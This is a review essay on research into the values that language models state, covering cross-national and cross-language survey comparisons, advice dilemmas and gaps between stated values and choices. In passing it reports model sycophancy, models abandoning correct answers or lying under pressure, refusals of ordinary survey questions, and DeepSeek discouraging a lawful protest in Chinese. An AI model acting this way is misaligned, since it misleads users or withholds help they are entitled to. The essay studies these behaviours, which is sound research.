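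Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its description was. Compared with Chinese models answering in Chinese, American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

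This comparison changes both the developer and the language, like the main comparison by Negru and colleagues. But Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from the same country answering in the same language. In English, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and environmentalism, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures associated with disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model was more favourable to those associated with central planning.

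### How both conclusions can be partly right

In the two recent studies, Negru and colleagues ask whether Chinese and American models differ in the same direction as people from the two countries, while Haslett and colleagues ask which country's people each model resembles more. Suppose Chinese people average 20 on some scale and Americans 60, while a Chinese model scores 55 and an American one 62. The models differ in the same direction as the people, but the Chinese model is closer to Americans (5 points away) than to Chinese people (35 points away).

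Haslett and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their survey. The developer's country had a small effect, and the models' lean towards Americans was about ten times as large. Their evidence is stronger than that of Negru and colleagues because it covers more models and compares them directly with thousands of people. It is good evidence that Chinese models don't generally state Chinese values on these subjects, but it doesn't rule out a modest national difference on subjects that neither of their questionnaires covers, such as working hours or internships.

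Some of what looks like a national difference may come from individual developers. With only two models per country, Qwen's answers can make the whole Chinese group look more hierarchical. Bladon and Bent also found that Qwen differed from other Chinese models in their test of international conflicts. After post-training, six of the seven models had moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. But of the four Chinese models, only Qwen clearly favoured China in English. Baichuan's and Zhipu's models were close to neutral, and 01.AI's model leaned against China by about two to one.

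### Political restrictions

Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires models to embody "socialist core values". A developer can comply by controlling what a model writes about leaders, protests or Taiwan without changing what it writes about casual sex or caring for one's parents. A Chinese model may therefore match the state's position on politics and still answer most value statements much as an American model does. So the favourable descriptions of Chinese leaders that Buyl and colleagues found are not evidence of Confucian family values.

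*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tries to separate these two influences. It compares the moral judgments about institutions that DeepSeek and four Western models gave in Chinese. DeepSeek was somewhat stricter. If its ratings were paired at random with those of the Western models, DeepSeek's would be stricter in about 58% of pairs, with ties split evenly. The paper attributes this difference to content moderation, as distinct from a pull towards Western moral norms that affected all the models in Chinese, including DeepSeek. This was an exploratory analysis of a single Chinese model, so the result may not hold for others.

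### Chinese models released in 2026

There is less evidence about the newest Chinese models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests DeepSeek V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 on Schwartz's values. Wightman and colleagues used English prompts to compare DeepSeek V4 and other models with respondents to the European Social Survey. DeepSeek V4's average match was 0.61, GPT-5.5's was 0.58 and Claude Opus 4.7's was 0.75, so GPT-5.5 scored much closer to the Chinese model than to the other American one.

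DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 may state different values despite their similar scores, because two models can match Europeans' answers equally well while giving different answers from each other. DeepSeek V4 was also less consistent than the others, giving the same answer in all 20 runs on only 15% of the questions, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Claude Opus 4.7. The survey has no Chinese respondents, so it can't show whether DeepSeek V4's answers are closer to those of people in China than its predecessors' were.

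## From survey answers to advice and everyday conversation

Most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires, but people rarely ask chatbots survey questions. A parent whose son has just come out would more likely ask what to say to him than ask for a rating of homosexuality from 1 to 10. If the positions a model states in surveys are not limited to surveys, the same values should also appear in this kind of advice.

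### The same items as survey questions and as dilemmas

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 World Values Survey items in two forms. In the survey form, the model saw the original question and scale and was told to choose the option that best represented its view, without explaining. It answered each item five times.

The advice form turned each item into a dilemma. For the item on homosexuality, a parent from a traditional family wrote that their 19-year-old son had just said he was gay, and asked what to do. For the item on military rule, a citizen of a corrupt country asked whether a military takeover is ever justified. That is still a request for an opinion, so not every dilemma tests whether a value appears without being asked for. Claude answered each dilemma once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries,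 giving 715 pieces of advice in total. The messages that named a country began "I'm writing to you from" Sweden, Egypt or another country.

Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree most, so the results cover Claude's views on divisive subjects such as sex, religion and gender roles, and probably make its values look more unusual than they are overall.

Claude refused to answer in 14.9% of the survey runs. Even at a temperature of 1, it gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 items with more than one usable answer.

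Across 52 items, Claude's answers correlated most closely with the average answers in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. The order near the top is uncertain, because Germany's margin of error (0.77 to 0.92) overlaps with that of the United States (0.63 to 0.86).

Even Libya's correlation is positive, but this may have little to do with shared values. Some items have two options and others ten or eleven, and the paper doesn't mention converting them to a common scale for this comparison. If they weren't converted, Claude and Libyans would both give higher numbers on the longer scales, which would raise the correlation whatever their views.

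### Answers beyond every country's average

On 31 of the 47 items, Claude's answer fell outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. These are some of them:

| Subject of the question | Scale | Claude's answer | Range of country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| Death penalty | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Army takeover | 1–11 | 1 | 2.87–8.58 |
| Income equality | 1–10 | 2 | 4.37–9.37 |
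| Drug addicts as neighbours | 1–2 | 2 | 1.01–1.64 |

Pourdavood's conclusion that Claude takes positions no human population holds is too strong, as the item on neighbours shows. The item allows only two answers, 1 for people who would object to living next to drug addicts and 2 for people who wouldn't. Claude answered 2. The average in the most tolerant country was 1.64, which means that 64% of people there gave the same answer as Claude. Claude would also have been outside the range of country averages if it had answered 1, because no country was unanimous.

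The same applies to the ends of longer scales. Anyone who gives homosexuality a 10 is above every country's average, including people in the country that averages 9.02. The count of 31 therefore largely measures how often Claude chose the end of a scale. Pourdavood acknowledges that this may inflate the result, and that the instruction to choose the best option may have encouraged extreme answers. Income equality is better evidence, since 2 isn't the end of the scale and the closest country averages 4.37.

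Claude looks less extreme when the items are combined. Pourdavood used some of them to calculate positions on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and Claude scored 1.88 on self-expression, compared with 1.87 for Denmark.

### Does the advice match the survey answers?

Pourdavood argues that the same values appear in models' survey answers and their advice, but the paper gives no figure for how closely the two agree on each item. It reports two correlations of 0.98, but they measure other things. One compares a person's scoring of the advice with a model's, and the other compares survey answers with and without the instruction to pick an option.

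A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 read each reply with the original survey question and scored the advice on the survey's scale. The scorer never gave more than 9 on a ten-point scale, although Claude had answered 10 to several of those questions in the survey. The advice may have been milder than the survey answers, or the scorer may have avoided the ends of the scale.

A bigger concern is that the scorer was the same model and was given the survey question. When the advice was ambiguous, the model might have scored it to match its own survey answer. This would make the advice look closer to the survey answers than it was, and would also hide differences between countries. A person who scored 40 of the replies differed from the model by only 0.175 points on average and never by more than one point. That is reassuring, but 40 replies are less than 6% of the total, and Pourdavood notes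 that the person and the model share a Western perspective.

In the survey, Claude often declined to say whether it believed in God, heaven or hell, but it refused none of the requests for advice. On dilemmas about religion and related values, 87% of its replies took a side or leaned towards one. When Pourdavood removed the survey instruction and sent only the question, refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4%. Yet of the 33 items that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, only eight got a different answer. Whether Claude states a position therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask, and it may still take a side when giving advice on a subject where it refuses to answer a survey question.

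When giving advice, Claude presented several perspectives but favored one of them in 61% of its replies, and gave a clear recommendation in another 30%. It was most direct on gender and family, where 80% of its replies were clear recommendations, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. It left the matter to the user's own culture or values in 3.5% of all replies.

### Naming the user's country

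Telling Claude where the user lived made almost no difference to the scores. Pourdavood measured the average change for each country using Cohen's *d*, a standardised measure on which 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. The changes ranged from −0.17 for Bangladesh to 0.09 for France, and none was statistically significant.

For 545 combinations of item and country, survey data made it possible to check whether the score moved towards the country's average. It stayed the same in 407, moved towards the average in 83 and moved away in 55, a net movement towards the country's values of 28 cases, or about 5%. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since Claude gave advice only once on each dilemma for each country.

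This is compatible with the finding that models can shift their answers when told to answer as an Egyptian, because someone writing from Egypt is not asking what most Egyptians think and may disagree with them.

Pourdavood goes further and describes the advice as substantively uniform across countries, but the scores can't establish that. Claude might tell a Swedish parent to support their gay son, and tell an Egyptian parent to support theirs and be careful about who else finds out. Both replies would get the same score for how justifiable homosexuality is, although the second takes account of a danger that the Swedish parent can ignore.

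Pourdavood links Claude's positions to its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out principles for training it. Consistently applying a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response would lead to answers at the end of the scale. But the study tested only Claude models, and Pourdavood accepts that the training text or other parts of the training could be responsible. If other developers' models gave similar answers, the constitution would be a less likely explanation.

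### Three chatbots in six languages

For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper based 15 questions on the World Values Survey, taking some directly from it and writing others as requests for advice. Human translators put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp then answered each question three times in each language, including English, for a total of 810 answers.

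On the agree-or-disagree questions, the answers barely varied by language. All three models disagreed strongly that a son's education should come before a daughter's. They often refused to answer whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. When they did answer, they typically agreed strongly, compared with only 12% of people in the World Values Survey. Because models from three developers gave similar liberal answers, Claude's constitution is less likely to be the main reason for its positions.

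Some requests for advice also got nearly the same response whatever the language. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument, every model told her in every language that it wasn't her fault and suggested sources of help. When a parent wrote that they didn't "believe in" their son being gay, ChatGPT gave similar advice in all six languages, including a suggestion to reconsider.

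Open questions produced more variation. Asked which qualities children should learn at home, ChatGPT emphasised good manners, independence and hard work in one Chinese answer, and tolerance, independence and perseverance in an English one. This difference may not reflect Chinese culture, since DeepSeek consistently put tolerance and respect first when asked in Chinese. Piper warns against cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

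The warning is sound, because three runs are too few to distinguish a cultural difference from chance. Suppose a model mentions good manners in half of its answers, whatever the language. In about one of every 32 comparisons between two languages, it would mention them in all three answers in one language and in none in the other. Comparing English with five other languages on 15 questions for three models makes 225 comparisons. If the answers to every question varied that much, about seven comparisons would show such a split by chance.

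Open answers can also differ in more ways. A model can list different virtues in two replies even though it would endorse all of them. Agree-or-disagree questions can hide small shifts. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that Claude's advice became more collectivist in local languages, and it may have detected shifts too small to appear in Piper's results.

The models also sometimes refused borderline questions in English and French, and less often in Spanish, but generally answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. As with the survey instruction, this difference affects whether a model states a position, but not necessarily the position itself.

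Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English in the chat window before replying in another language, and suggests that this could explain the uniform answers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the dilemma. But it can't explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning stage. Piper also asked most of the questions through the developers' programming interfaces, where Claude may not have reasoned first.

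### Advice about a protest

DeepSeek showed the clearest difference between languages. A user wanted to attend a protest against new labour laws, but their sister had said it was dangerous. DeepSeek helped the user reassure her in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going, for instance by suggesting lawful petitions instead. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting even in Chinese, so the language alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's reply.

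DeepSeek may have been following the Chinese government's preferences, or it may have inferred that someone writing in Chinese probably lives in China, where a protest carries more risk. Researchers could test this by having the user mention that they live in Taipei or Singapore. If DeepSeek discouraged the protest just as strongly, the risk of protesting in China would be a poor explanation.

Other Chinese models don't necessarily behave the same way. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in several languages and let them answer freely. Some Chinese models criticised the government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented.

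### Expressed values in real conversations

The dilemmas in these studies are invented, but *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined what Claude 3 and 3.5 models wrote in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. A language model extracted the values each reply stated or demonstrated, without showing the researchers private information. People who checked its work agreed with it 98.8% of the time.

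The result was a list of 3,307 values. Claude mostly expressed practical and epistemic values, and some, such as transparency, appeared across many kinds of conversation. Claude also tended to go along with the values users expressed. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. A user who describes their own convictions may therefore influence Claude's reply more than one who only names a country.

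In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* used this list to compare 20 languages. The researchers first merged the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones. They then took 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three models and the 20 languages. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. A statistical procedure then found groups of values that tended to occur together and arranged them along four axes:

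| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference – Caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth – Rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth – Brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor – Execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation |

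The researchers controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Without these controls, Claude could seem warmer in Hindi simply because Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often. But controlling for users' values can also remove differences that users experience. If Arabic speakers expressed religious values more often and Claude went along with them, its replies in Arabic would be more religious, and the adjusted comparison would leave that difference out.

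Claude varied most between languages on the warmth-to-rigor and candor-to-execution axes. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It varied less on the deference-to-caution axis, where it was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.17 standard deviations from the average towards warmth, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.10 towards rigor. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Sonnet would be warmer than a random one with Opus about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Readers couldn't recognise a gap of this size between two languages from a single reply, but it could matter over millions of replies.

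The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, this is 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. Two languages could therefore match on all four axes and still differ in how often Claude expresses respect for elders or religious duty. None of the axes corresponds to the contrasts that cultural surveys measure, such as tradition versus secularism.

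### Warmth is a manner

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude's warmth consisted of polite language, humour, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, its rigor consisted of challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Warmth and rigor describe how Claude treats the user rather than what it considers right. For example, a warm reply in Hindi and a rigorous one in Russian could both advise a parent to support a gay son, though the first might praise the parent for asking and the second might point out that nothing the parent did made him gay.

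A model's tone can still affect the substance of its advice. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. If a warmer tone in Hindi led Claude to leave out a serious flaw, the Hindi speaker would get worse advice, but that advice would not reflect a different view of family, religion or work. Deference comes closer to a moral difference, because a very deferential model might not disagree with a parent who wants to reject their son, even though the parent needs it to.

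Part of the difference may also come from the labelling. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. It might count ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warmth, because polite Hindi uses a respectful form of "you" that English lacks. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. This is a good check because fair labelling should give a conversation the same labels after translation. The company still couldn't rule out some bias.

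Developers can change this kind of behaviour through training. In a separate study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic describes creating training data on such guidance for Opus 4.7. When giving relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic (told users what they wanted to hear) half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic might also be able to reduce differences in warmth between languages if it decided that they were a fault.

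### Should the advice depend on the language?

Piper welcomes the similarity of the models' answers across languages. If a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, that is the right answer in Hindi as well as in English, and Piper doesn't want developers to train sexist models to suit users with sexist views. Piper also values people around the world sharing one reality instead of living in separate bubbles. This argument doesn't require neutral models. Piper accepts that the modern internet has shaped them, but argues that removing its biases would only introduce others.

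Others see the similarity as a fault. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) point out that a model can communicate well in a language without representing the culture of its speakers. A key concern for them is that models reflect American rather than local values. Pourdavood adds that the people who wrote Claude's constitution worked within one cultural tradition, while people everywhere depend on the result. A student in a collectivist society who wants help with a family dilemma gets it from a model trained on principles that the student had no part in writing. If people publish what they write with such models, and developers train new models on it, the range of values could narrow further.

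Separating circumstances from values removes some of this disagreement. Pourdavood wants models to help people deal with the laws and social pressures they face, not to endorse harmful practices. A model can warn an Egyptian parent about the risks to a gay son without changing its view of homosexuality, which is consistent with Piper's argument.

The conflict remains when the values themselves are incompatible. Suppose a family can pay for only one child to attend university, and the parents believe the son should go. A model that adapted to them would help them explain the decision to their daughter, while one that followed Piper's view would tell them she has an equal claim. The language of the request is a poor way to choose between these replies. The daughter might ask for advice in the same language, and a model that deferred to majority opinion among its speakers could side with her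 parents. Adapting to what users say about their own values would avoid this mistake, but the model would still give the parents and the daughter opposite advice.

Anthropic has not decided how much variation it wants between languages. Claude's constitution sets out core values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but doesn't specify how they should vary. The existing differences may arise because Claude follows different conversational norms, which could be desirable, or because its training worked better in some languages than in others. Anthropic doesn't yet know which differences the speakers of each language would want to keep, and it hasn't measured how the differences affect them. To do so, it suggests it could ask users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude or the quality of Claude's decisions.

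## Whether stated positions predict a model's choices

Models can make decisions for users as well as advise them, for example when they manage a calendar or negotiate a price. Users who rely on a model this way need to know whether its survey answers predict its choices, such as whether a model that ranks family above work will avoid scheduling a meeting during a family dinner. Researchers test this by comparing the principles a model states with its choices in concrete cases.

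### Comparing a principle with concrete cases

*Alignment Revisited* starts from 23 general questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas, risk, fairness and returning favours. The comparison has four steps:

1. Ask the general question in ten paraphrases, with two possible answers. The share of answers that favour a principle is the stated preference.
2. Present concrete cases with two options, each of which fits one of two competing principles. Change one detail at a time, such as the number of people affected.
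3. Take the share of choices that favour the principle as the revealed preference.
4. Measure the difference:

deviation = |P(principle in concrete cases) − P(principle in general question)|

GPT-4.1's choices deviated from its stated principles by 0.37 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.36. A model has a deviation of 0.37 if, for example, it endorses a principle in all ten paraphrases but follows it in 63% of the cases. GPT-4.1 deviated most on returning favours (0.62) and least on fairness (0.20). Claude 3.7 Sonnet took sides in concrete cases but gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts demanded a choice, so the researchers had no stated preference to compare with its choices.

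A model can have an average deviation of 0.37 and still follow its principle most of the time, as in the example above. Chance also produces deviations. With ten general answers and ten cases, a model that answered everything by tossing a coin would have an average deviation of about 0.18.

Answers to some of the general questions also don't determine what a model should choose in specific cases. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and it steered a car into one pedestrian to spare five others. It refused to steer into two people to spare five. In the study, this counts as abandoning a utilitarian principle. But the general question covered only one life for five, and someone can accept that trade without accepting every trade that saves lives overall.

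In answer to another general question, GPT-4.1 said that people put looks ahead of money when they choose a partner. When told that it was Peter, it chose the more attractive partner, and when told that it was Kate, it chose the one with the higher income. The general answer is a belief about people and the two choices are role-play, so they don't contradict each other. It is more telling that the model justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned her sex, although the other details were the same as in Peter's case.

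### The answer format can create or remove a gap

*Mind the Gap* measured how much the result depends on the options a model has. It used 16 values from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. The 24 models first compared pairs of values in the abstract, then answered 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. The study ranked the values separately from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

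| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Model must take a side | Model must take a side | Differs widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Model may stay neutral | Model must take a side | Higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Model may stay neutral | Model may stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same Llama model therefore looks inconsistent under the first format and fairly consistent under the second. When a model has to choose between two values it hardly distinguishes, its answer is nearly arbitrary, and a neutral option removes such answers from the ranking. In the second format, more capable models tended to have higher correlations (0.58 across 16 models).

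The near-zero correlations in the third format are not good evidence that models act against their stated values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of those pairs, only 12 comparisons are left for ranking all 16 values, too few for a reliable ranking.

The study also gave each model its own stated ranking as a standing instruction before the dilemmas, to bring its choices closer to that ranking. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. A ranking of 16 abstract words may be too vague to decide a detailed case.

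### Stated values and chosen actions in 12 countries

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) added culture to the comparison. They combined 12 countries, including the United States, Germany, Egypt, Nigeria and the Philippines, with 11 topics such as family, work, religion and health. For each combination they tested 56 values from Schwartz's theory, for a total of 7,392 cases.

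In every prompt, the researchers told the model to suppose it was from a particular country. In the first task, the model rated how strongly it agreed with a value, such as "Obedient: dutiful, meeting obligations". In the second, it chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. A language model had written the descriptions of these actions. The researchers used eight wordings of each task, averaged the answers and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree".

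They summarised the match between the two tasks with an F1 score for disagreement:

F1 = 2 · B / (2 · B + M)

Here *B* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value in both tasks, and *M* is the number of mismatches. A perfect match would score 1. Of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.18. Shen and colleagues conclude that models' stated values align poorly with their actions.

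Their own count of mismatches gives a milder picture. The two tasks disagreed in only 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other models in between. The F1 scores are nevertheless low because they ignore every case in which a model accepted the value both times, and those are the large majority. For GPT-4o-mini, the published figures imply roughly the following:

| | Chose the action expressing the value | Chose the action rejecting it |
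|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | 5,510 | 415 |
| Disagreed with the value | 730 | 740 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the action that matched its stated position 93% of the time when it had endorsed a value, but only half the time when it had rejected one. An F1 score for agreement instead of disagreement would be about 0.91, but that overstates how well the stated values predict actions, because the model mostly agreed in both tasks. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated but equally skewed towards agreement, they would still have matched in about 71% of cases. Shen and colleagues observed a match in 85%, so the stated values do predict the actions, but far from perfectly.

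GPT-3.5-turbo's very low score has a simpler cause. Judging by the figures, the model chose the action that expressed a value about 97% of the time, whatever it had said about that value. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. In 903 of Claude Sonnet 4's 1,106 mismatches, by contrast, the model endorsed a value and then chose the action that rejected it.

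### Are the gaps larger outside the West?

All seven models had lower average F1 scores for the Asian and African countries than for the Western ones:

| Model | US, Canada, UK, Germany, France, Australia | India, Pakistan, Philippines, Nigeria, Egypt, Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.38 |
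| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.19 | 0.17 |

This could mean that models act less consistently when they play people from Asia and Africa, but the F1 score also falls when a model rejects fewer values. If there are 15 mismatches in 100 cases and the model rejects 20 values in both tasks, the score is 40/55, or 0.73. If it rejects only ten in both, with the same number of mismatches, the score is 20/35, or 0.57. A model playing a Ugandan may well accept obedience and religious devotion more readily than one playing a German. The number of mismatches in each country would be a better measure of consistency.

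Both tasks named a country, so they mainly measure how consistently a model role-plays a Nigerian or a Filipino. Shen and colleagues also didn't vary the prompt language.

### When the action doesn't contradict the value

Some mismatches may come from errors in the actions. People from nine of the countries checked 90 actions and judged that 88% correctly expressed or rejected the value. If about one action in eight is wrong, that could explain a good part of a 14–19% mismatch rate, although a faulty action won't always produce a mismatch. Differences in wording are a less likely explanation, because within each task 89–98% of a model's answers across the eight wordings matched its most common answer.

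Even a correctly labelled action may not conflict with what the model said. In one example, a model playing an Indian rejected "social power", which the prompt defined as control over others and dominance. It then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which most managers do without wanting to dominate anyone. In another, a model playing an American endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group openly when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support", as loyal people also do. In a third example, the conflict is real. A model playing a German rejected dominance and then chose to interrupt others in political debates to get its way.

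A gap between a model's stated values and its choices doesn't prove that the model lacks those values, just as it doesn't for people. However, the practical obstacles that often explain the gap in people don't apply to a model. Someone who believes in recycling may skip it because the bins are far away or because they are in a hurry, while a model only has to select the written action that fits the value. The fairest comparison would be to give people both of Shen and colleagues' tasks and count their mismatches.

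In a 1977 review, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein concluded that people's attitudes predict their behaviour well only when both concern the same action and the same target. By that standard, a model's answer to "Work should always come first" would be a poor predictor of whether it will move a particular family dinner to meet a client's request, and its answer to "A client's request should take priority over a family dinner" would be a better one.

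### Does a model know what drives its choices?

A survey relies on a model's own account of its priorities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how accurate such accounts are. They had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep to the treatment. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most in its choice.

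From 400 such problems on each theme, the researchers estimated how much weight each attribute had in a model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + Σ weight · (A's level − B's level)

The study tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without reasoning. The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, so the models' priorities were fairly stable. But the attribute a model named was the most influential one in the formula only 61.0% of the time.

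Part of that shortfall comes from the formula. When it predicts the wrong option, the attribute it picks out supports the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. Excluding those cases would raise the match rate to about 76%. That is only moderately good, because randomly naming one of the attributes that favour the model's choice would produce a match about 60% of the time if the three levels were equally common. Matches were much more frequent when one attribute clearly outweighed the others.

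The researchers also examined 314 cases in which the formula's attribute differed from the one the model named. Deleting the information about the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of these cases, while deleting the information about the named attribute changed it in 36%. In these cases, a model's earlier choices were a better guide to what influenced its decision than its own explanation was.

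Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models' descriptions of themselves are specific to the model at all. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, lying under pressure and treating demographic groups differently. They then asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would behave this way in different situations. The average correlations between predictions and behaviour were:

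| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
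| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers contained some information about how AI systems behave in general but hardly any about the particular model answering. When the models were shown the test questions, their answers fitted their own behaviour (0.27) barely better than that of other models (0.25). Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general lowered the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by an average of 15 percentage points. The larger models did not describe themselves more accurately, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

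These behaviours have little to do with family or religion, so the correlations can't be carried over to value statements. The same method could still be used to study value statements, and it would provide a control that the cultural studies lack. If nearly all models reject job discrimination in a survey and avoid it when they screen applicants, any model's survey answer will predict any other model's conduct. To show that a stated position reveals something about a particular model, researchers would have to find that it predicts that model's choices better than other models' stated positions do. Shen and colleagues could check this with their existing data, since all seven models answered the same cases.

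### Preferences that carry over and preferences that don't

Some stated preferences predict behaviour very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which of 72 potential donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on where to donate. The rankings from their advice and their stated preferences had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so Ajzen and Fishbein would have predicted a close match.

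The connection weakened in tasks that were less like the original question. In a reading test, models were told that correct answers would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In longer tasks with tools, preferences had no detectable effect.

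Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same with rankings more directly related to culture. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or among followers of different religions. Their choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if they won. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of pairs, indistinguishable from chance. When the models were directly urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting work in 76.8% of comparisons.

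This is a demanding test, because differences in values need not affect the quality of someone's work. A conscientious translator, for example, does equally good work for a client whose religion they don't share. A model's equal effort may be a separate value or a result of training. A model's ranking of countries therefore doesn't show that it serves people from some of them worse.

Stated preferences can also fail to predict decisions with something at stake, at least within a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated from models' answers how much weight they gave to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then used the estimates to predict the last round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the outcomes most consistently on the model's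 own payoff.

### Choices in different languages

If stated positions change with the prompt language, choices might too. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested this with 19 models in 107 languages in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. In each of 460 scenarios, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, and the model completes a sentence saying which group the car should save. The scenarios vary the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The researchers ran each scenario with the two groups in both orders, at a temperature of zero, and compared the results with about 40 million human answers from an earlier online experiment.

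The models' choices varied by language, with a standard deviation across languages of 14.7 to 24.7 (apparently percentage points), depending on the model. For example, Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages. Its choices matched people's no better in widely spoken languages than in others, and for most models the number of speakers made no significant difference.

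The differences between languages show little sign of following culture. When the researchers grouped languages by Llama's choices, English, Finnish and Chinese fell into the same group. In another group, which includes Hungarian and Kazakh, the model saved the fitter person about half the time. This could mean it treats both people equally, or only that it kept picking the option in the same position. Some of the variation may also come from errors by Google Translate, which produced all the versions. The study's five research questions don't cover whether asking in a language, rather than in English, brings the model's choices closer to those of that language's speakers.

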